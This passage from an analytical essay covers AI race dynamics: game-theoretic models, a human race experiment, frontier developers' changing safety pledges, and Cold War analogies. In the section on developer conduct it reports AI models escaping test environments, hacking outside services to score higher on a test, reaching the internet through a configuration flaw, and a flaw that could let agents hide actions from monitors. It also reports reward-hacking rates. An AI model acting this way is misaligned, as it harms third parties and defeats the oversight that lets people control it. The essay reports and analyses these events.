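In one of the paper's examples, the two firms earn shares of a growing prize, and the hazard rate rises as the technology advances. If being ahead does not affect a firm's share, the two limits coincide at about 1.0 units of development, by which point the chance of disaster is 22%. With a moderate advantage to being ahead, the lower limit is 1.9 (a 44% chance of disaster) and the upper limit is 3.5 (78%). In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms continue to the upper limit, so perfect information stops the race only once the chance of disaster has reached 78%.

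Slow detection can lead the firms to go even further. A firm that stops first loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival notices and stops too. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although there are other equilibria in which the firms stop. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they wait and go past the upper limit. They exceed it by less as detection gets faster.

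In the paper's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average, whereas a continuing race would bring disaster after an average of one unit. Firms that are certain of each other's rationality can therefore avoid racing forever even with poor monitoring, at least when the danger is this great.

### Trust, and how transparency can hurt

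Doubts about the rival are more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm may face a "crazy" rival that never stops, whatever it sees. They measure trust as the odds that the rival is rational. They consider a situation so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did.

With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, because a firm that stops will probably be the only one. With intermediate trust, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, a firm is willing to risk stopping first. Two rational firms could still both race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most 25% when the odds are twice the level at which high trust begins.

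Increasing transparency can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose two rational firms plan to stop on the same day, but each could keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof prolongs the danger, which gives each firm a reason to stop as planned. When news is faster, the wait is shorter, so each firm is tempted to wait and the plan collapses. Once news is fast enough, the problem goes away, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

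In the paper's example, with odds of 0.09, stopping together is possible when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. Between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but below 0.56 restraint becomes possible again.

Odds of 0.09 mean only an 8% chance that the rival is rational. That is enough to support restraint here because stopping together is worth about eight times as much as racing forever. If the danger were milder, firms would need to be more confident that their rivals are rational.

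In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, more transparency only helps, because the firms are already holding back and need to detect a rival speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are waiting to see a rival stop, so a firm gains more from waiting if it would learn of the stop quickly.

*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If finished systems remain dangerous, stopping only protects firms from further increases in the hazard, so a severe but constant hazard gives them no reason to stop. A higher hazard can prolong the race, because the firms have less to lose. If firms can restart, the upper limit no longer holds, although the threat of restarting could lead them to stop earlier.

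### How people behaved in a simple race

The firms in both papers calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned them more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

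The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

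In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, so mutual restraint was better for both players in the two riskier groups. But even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival would win the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect 99 units.

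Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

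The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk.

The more interesting findings are exploratory and come from regressions of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe move. In the most detailed regressions, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after accounting for the player's own first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with the rival, either figure means that the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled.

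The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind. Without the first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant. In simpler regressions it was positive. The estimates also imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival took more risks when ahead.

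Both findings have less support in the preregistered type of regression, where neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor race position (p = 0.064) is significant at the usual 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the results are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

If the copying is real, it makes the models' threat of racing more believable, because people do seem to speed up when a rival does. But one reckless or mistaken move could then also set off a race that neither side wanted. The experiment cannot show how hidden AI models or delayed news would change this, because players saw each other's moves after every round.

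Unlike executives, the players had no investors or employees to answer to, and they were competing for a £2 prize. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

Using AI models as players does not yet overcome these limits. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and changing the required answer format could change their later choices.

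The experiment differs most from Fudenberg and Koh's models in that its risk was private. A player's Unsafe choices could never ruin the rival, and a player who lost the race faced no danger of a setback. In both models, a disaster ends the profits of both firms, which is why a firm may stop or slow down when its rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not test shared risk.

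## What frontier developers did under competitive pressure, 2023 to 2026

Developers' published policies, releases and pauses can be compared with theoretical models of competition. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its safety standards because its rivals have lowered theirs, so standards keep falling. Between 2023 and 2026, several leading developers did weaken their safety promises, and some gave competition as a reason. They also stopped training runs and held back models at some expense, mostly after they learned of a danger from an accident.

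### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and which safeguards it then applies. OpenAI revised it in April 2025. The announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, included a clause about competitors: if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said that it would first do four things:

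- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause in cases of misuse. If a rival already sells a model that helps people build a weapon, OpenAI protects few people by withholding a similar one, because anyone who wants the help can go to the rival. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second unsafe system can cause an accident of its own.

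If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful company to release a dangerous model would set the standard, and the rest would only have to stay somewhat above it. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition, possibly while losing business to that rival. The clause could also work as a deterrent, like the threat to resume racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it would only deter a rival that stood to lose something if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, and a company that ignores the risk might not mind.

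The clause reserves the right to lower a standard but does not itself lower one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and a more immediate change in the same revision, which made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary.

OpenAI revised its risk framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Race models predict shorter reviews, but automation could also explain them. The revised framework relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and software can do in hours what once took testers weeks. To know whether the reviews got worse, we would need to know how many problems they caught and how many came to light only after release.

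Some companies have not published a full safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an expert panel told four of the nine companies it graded to publish one: Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) in China. The panel also found no procedure at xAI that connected dangerous test results to decisions about whether to release a model.

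### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise than OpenAI in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

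Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026). GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

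Gan's model partly supports the argument. In it, a lab that slowed down alone lost nearly all its chance of winning the prize, though it still reduced the risk. But every lab can make the same argument at the same time. A pledge to pause is also most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on.

Anthropic's defenders say the old pledge was never as firm as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If they are right, Anthropic changed less in February than the headlines suggested, but the public had been relying on a weaker promise than it realised.

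Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added duties. It provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and for Risk Reports with rules on external review. The company's announcement (Anthropic, 2026) described the changes as a way to increase transparency and accountability. In effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain its conduct. How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would have stopped, which nobody can now find out.

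Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute advised the company to reverse the "walk-back".

The institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. This is the best evidence for a race to the bottom, because four rivals moved in the same direction and some cited each other's behaviour as a reason. It is not conclusive, because companies can also move together for a common reason, such as discovering that the original pledges were impractical.

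In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was also rewriting its framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules. A company can't waive a legal duty because a rival has been careless, so those rules limit how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards under the clause on competitors.

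### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. The models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

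OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored the work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

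The changes to monitoring may matter more than the pause, because they last. OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to models at or above the capability of Sol, one of its recent models. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

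OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed computing budget, a developer that monitored everything at that rate would run its models about 17% less than a rival that monitored nothing. OpenAI accepted this overhead without any assurance that its competitors would do the same, although a race should push companies to avoid it.

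The breach had changed OpenAI's incentives, though. The company now risked lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and it had learned that its models were more dangerous to train and test than it had assumed. It reported that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but outsiders cannot measure that cost.

### More pauses, and a shelved model

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

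OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until 23 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its training pause. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

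Other companies also held back. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

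The shelved release is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But the delay was short, and by November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

Governments caused some of the year's delays, so counting every late release as self-restraint would give the companies too much credit. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models on national security grounds, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*.

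Developers can pause voluntarily and still be in a race. In Gan's model, racing labs accept a delay if it removes enough danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms slow down on their own once the hazard is high enough. A company that discovers its models can break out of a test environment has good reason to stop for a while, whatever its rivals are doing. Signs of a race would be pauses that were too short, or companies that waited for an accident before pausing. OpenAI's training pauses did follow accidents, but nobody knows how long the developers would have paused if they had decided together.

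### Whether customers reward safety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that competition gives companies a reason to take care, because those with unsafe products lose customers. In September 2026 he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported.

Askell and colleagues describe this standard result, which holds if buyers know how dangerous a product is and bear the danger themselves. Some AI failures meet those conditions. In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, so a business that asks for a software repair may get code that passes its tests but doesn't work. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, which may put the customer's own data at risk.

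Models differ enormously on both. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public comparison in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results:

| Failure | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
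| Prompt injection within 15 attacks | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The low rates give Zuckerberg's argument some support, since they show that companies can do well on problems that hurt their customers. But companies also chose to release the models with high rates. Buyers may not have known which models did better, because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests. If independent comparisons become common, the market could reward this kind of safety more than it has so far.

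Customers can push a developer towards weaker safeguards against misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write malware gets what he wanted from the product, and the harm falls on someone who isn't the developer's customer. A safeguard that refuses his request makes the product worse for him, and it may also annoy an honest security researcher who asks for something similar.

The Hugging Face breach occurred when OpenAI's models broke out during the company's own testing. No product was involved and the victims were outsiders, so no customer could have prevented it by buying from another company.

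Some of this harm can come back to the company responsible by damaging its reputation. Altman said the shift in focus towards safety would be costly but worthwhile because it would maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But damage to reputation depends on people finding out about the harm. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might never have known if OpenAI had not uncovered it in its own review.

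Customers have the least influence over the largest risks. In the example of Alder and Birch, a careless release added $100 million to the expected damage, or $1 per person if it fell evenly on 100 million people. A customer who cared only about his own safety would therefore pay at most $1 extra to prevent the release, and less in practice, because his purchase alone would not determine whether it happened. Zuckerberg's argument is sound for defects that buyers can see and suffer from, but it does not resolve the concern about catastrophic risk.

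### Different companies under the same pressure

Competition alone cannot explain how developers behave, because companies in the same market behave very differently. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with a top score of 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

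Companies can also change course quickly. In the December 2025 edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Meta rose to fourth and xAI dropped to seventh. The reviewers credited Meta with describing the risks it looks for in more detail, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Competitive pressure may differ somewhat between developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and the three companies that failed all trail the leaders in capability. Those three may also have less money to spend on safety. But Meta improved even though it was also behind.

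The reviewers' advice also shows how competitive pressure can influence safety decisions inside a company. They asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' approval. Executives answer for revenue and market share, so a safety team they can overrule offers little protection when a rival is about to launch.

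The index combines technical tests with governance, disclosure and published policies, so it does not measure safety directly. eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how individual models perform. Google DeepMind, for example, came third overall, while Google's models have some of the best and worst results in Gray Swan's comparison. The institute also has a position in the debate, since its president, Max Tegmark, blames the low grades on a lack of regulation. Its reviewers collected evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach or the pauses.

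In December 2025, companies received only Ds and Fs for preparation for existential risk. In July 2026, the best grade was a C−, though most companies still scored D or below. Small changes in a panel's opinion are weak evidence of progress, but a steady race to the bottom should have lowered the grades.

### What the companies would have done without rivals

Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without competitors, so it is hard to tell how much competition affected its policies. A company might weaken a safety pledge because rivals are close, because its leaders now think the risk is smaller, because investors want revenue, or because the promised tests turned out to be impractical, and the revised policy could look much the same in each case. Even a monopolist would spend too little on safety, because other people would bear part of the damage its systems caused.

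The companies' own explanations call for caution because blaming competition is convenient for them. In explaining why Anthropic dropped the pledge, Kaplan placed some of the responsibility on its rivals. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which earns the company credit for restraint and supports its call for standards that would bind everyone. Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). All of these statements could be sincere, but they can't establish what caused the decisions.

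Employees' accounts are somewhat more credible than their employers', because employees have less reason to excuse a broken promise. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for joint pacing. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". But most signatories probably did not make the decisions in question, and people who sign a petition for joint action are likely to believe that acting alone doesn't work.

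Anthropic's later conduct complicates Kaplan's explanation. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out what AI legislation should include and described steps the company had already taken on its own. Developers can evidently still take some unilateral steps under competition, at least where those steps set them back less than a pause would.

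If a company repeatedly cut its testing short when a rival was about to launch, and tested for longer when no launch was near, competition would be the most likely cause. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each round of testing began and ended, and what the company knew about its rivals' plans. Internal messages could provide more direct evidence.

Common standards would also help test whether fear of falling behind explains developers' conduct. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. As a step towards a shared measure of progress, it has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If regulators held every developer to the same verified standard and some still tried to get around it, fear of falling behind would be a much less convincing excuse.

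## The missile gap, the Soviet weapons programme and the argument from China

If American developers had to follow common standards, their one remaining excuse would be that Chinese developers did not have to. In 2026 people often made this argument against slowing down. One episode from the Cold War weakens the argument, and another supports it. In the late 1950s the United States raced against a Soviet missile force that mostly did not exist. In the 1970s it gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly built more.

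### A race against missiles that weren't there

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies made their highest forecast of the Soviet ICBM force that December, estimating that it could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961.

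Spy satellites then photographed much of the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the agencies estimated the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the CIA later judged even that estimate somewhat high. The table compares forecasts from 1960, recorded in the CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with the revised estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

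| Soviet ICBM launchers | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | September 1961 estimate of current force | 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | about 50 | 700 | about 250 |

The analysts had monitored the test flights and knew that the missile worked, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders would do with it. The first ICBM was cumbersome, and the agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Moscow had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

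Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted a briefing in February 1961 that called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". His analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. They also reasoned that finding no evidence of deployment did not prove there was none, because they couldn't watch most of the country. This was reasonable, but it meant that a failure to find deployed missiles could not lower the forecast.

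The agencies had exaggerated elsewhere, but the same new information strongly supported their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

Several parties gained from the error. The Air Force, which gave the highest figure every time, would operate the American ICBMs, so a larger Soviet force justified a larger budget for it. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet government also gained, because its propaganda, which according to the September estimate had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", cost much less than building the missiles.

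After taking office in 1961, Kennedy sped up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-based Polaris missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. In a speech that year, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the government settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it had corrected its false forecasts, so they can't explain the whole build-up. By then the programme had budgets, factories and supporters in Congress, and it kept them after the forecasts were corrected.

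### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It had no inspection system. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

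The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker while it worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for ending the American biological weapons programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues investigated in the city and reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A senior Biopreparat scientist had already defected in 1989, and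 President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme existed.

A rival can therefore spend almost 20 years exploiting restraint that nobody verifies. But the harm from such cheating depends on how useful the weapon is, and the United States seems to have lost little by stopping. Nixon's government thought that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union never found a way to turn its secret arsenal into a political or military advantage.

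The Soviet programme also depended partly on a mistaken belief. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme. Inspections could have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet scientists that the American one had ended.

### The claim that China would overtake

In September 2026, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins", *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports. He then called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because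 it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports.

In the September essay that Trump was responding to, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and everyone else, but he still argued for a slowdown. Under his plan, the United States would protect its lead by continuing to withhold its most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and would eventually need China's cooperation to slow development worldwide.

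Whether a slowdown would end the United States' lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the size of the lead, and on what Chinese developers do in the meantime.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch had earlier put the average lag of open-weight models from all countries at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, cited outside estimates of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

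If the American lead is seven months, OpenAI's 11-day training pause barely reduced it. A one-year delay, the most that Gan allowed in one version of the common rule, would put Chinese developers about five months ahead if they kept up their pace. They might slow down too, though, if they advance partly by learning from American models.

These estimates have serious limits. They predate the strongest models of 2026 and compare only released models, whereas the models that matter most in a race may be unreleased. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which would make a gap look smaller than it is. The average gap across many skills can differ from the gap in the skills that worry governments most, such as hacking. Bessent's concern about cyberattacks would remain even if the American lead were large, because a Chinese model doesn't have to be the world's best to be useful to a hacker.

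The gap in hardware may be much longer. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", although he was defending restrictions on chip sales at the time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is close, at least if both sides know how close they are.

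The missile analysts' mistake is a warning against inferring China's plans from its capabilities. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States lets them buy, while they try to build their own. A country sprinting to train the strongest model next year would probably take every good chip it could get, while one preparing for a long contest might prefer to stop relying on American suppliers. The low orders are therefore weak evidence against a Chinese sprint, but not evidence that China would stop if the United States did.

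### When talk of a race feeds the race

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for governments to talk to each other. Each side can then point to the other's rhetoric as a reason to hurry, much as the United States did with Soviet boasts about missiles.

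China's response to Amodei's essay gives this some support. He had proposed a slowdown along with restrictions on China, and Chinese officials and state media responded mainly to the restrictions. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

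Chinese leaders could easily see a proposal to slow down together while one side keeps the best chips as a request to accept second place permanently. But Castillo and Chan also report that Chen called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. Chinese leaders may therefore share some of the worry about safety and still reject the American terms.

These are only words, and nobody has shown that any Chinese developer sped up because of them. Softer language would not be enough either, since the Soviet biological weapons programme grew even after the United States publicly gave up such weapons. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument does establish that exaggerating a rival's progress can do harm, even when the speaker means it as a precaution.

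### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used them partly to object to American restrictions, as Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

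Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces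 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Afterwards, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that this was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China, and that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

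An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It can't reveal a secret training run, because it carries only what each government chooses to report. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, for example, the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Governments ordered the missiles and the biological weapons, whereas companies develop frontier AI and sell it. This makes some of the competition easier to observe, because a missile can deter without leaving its silo, but a developer has to release a model to earn money from it, and outsiders can then test it. A baseless claim that China was ahead would be hard to sustain if Chinese companies kept releasing models that performed worse than their rivals'.

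An agreement with China would not end the race, because American developers would still compete with each other for customers and investors. In Gan's model, three labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe with no foreign rivals. The argument from China is also useful to developers that want to avoid regulation, much as high missile estimates were useful to the Air Force. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

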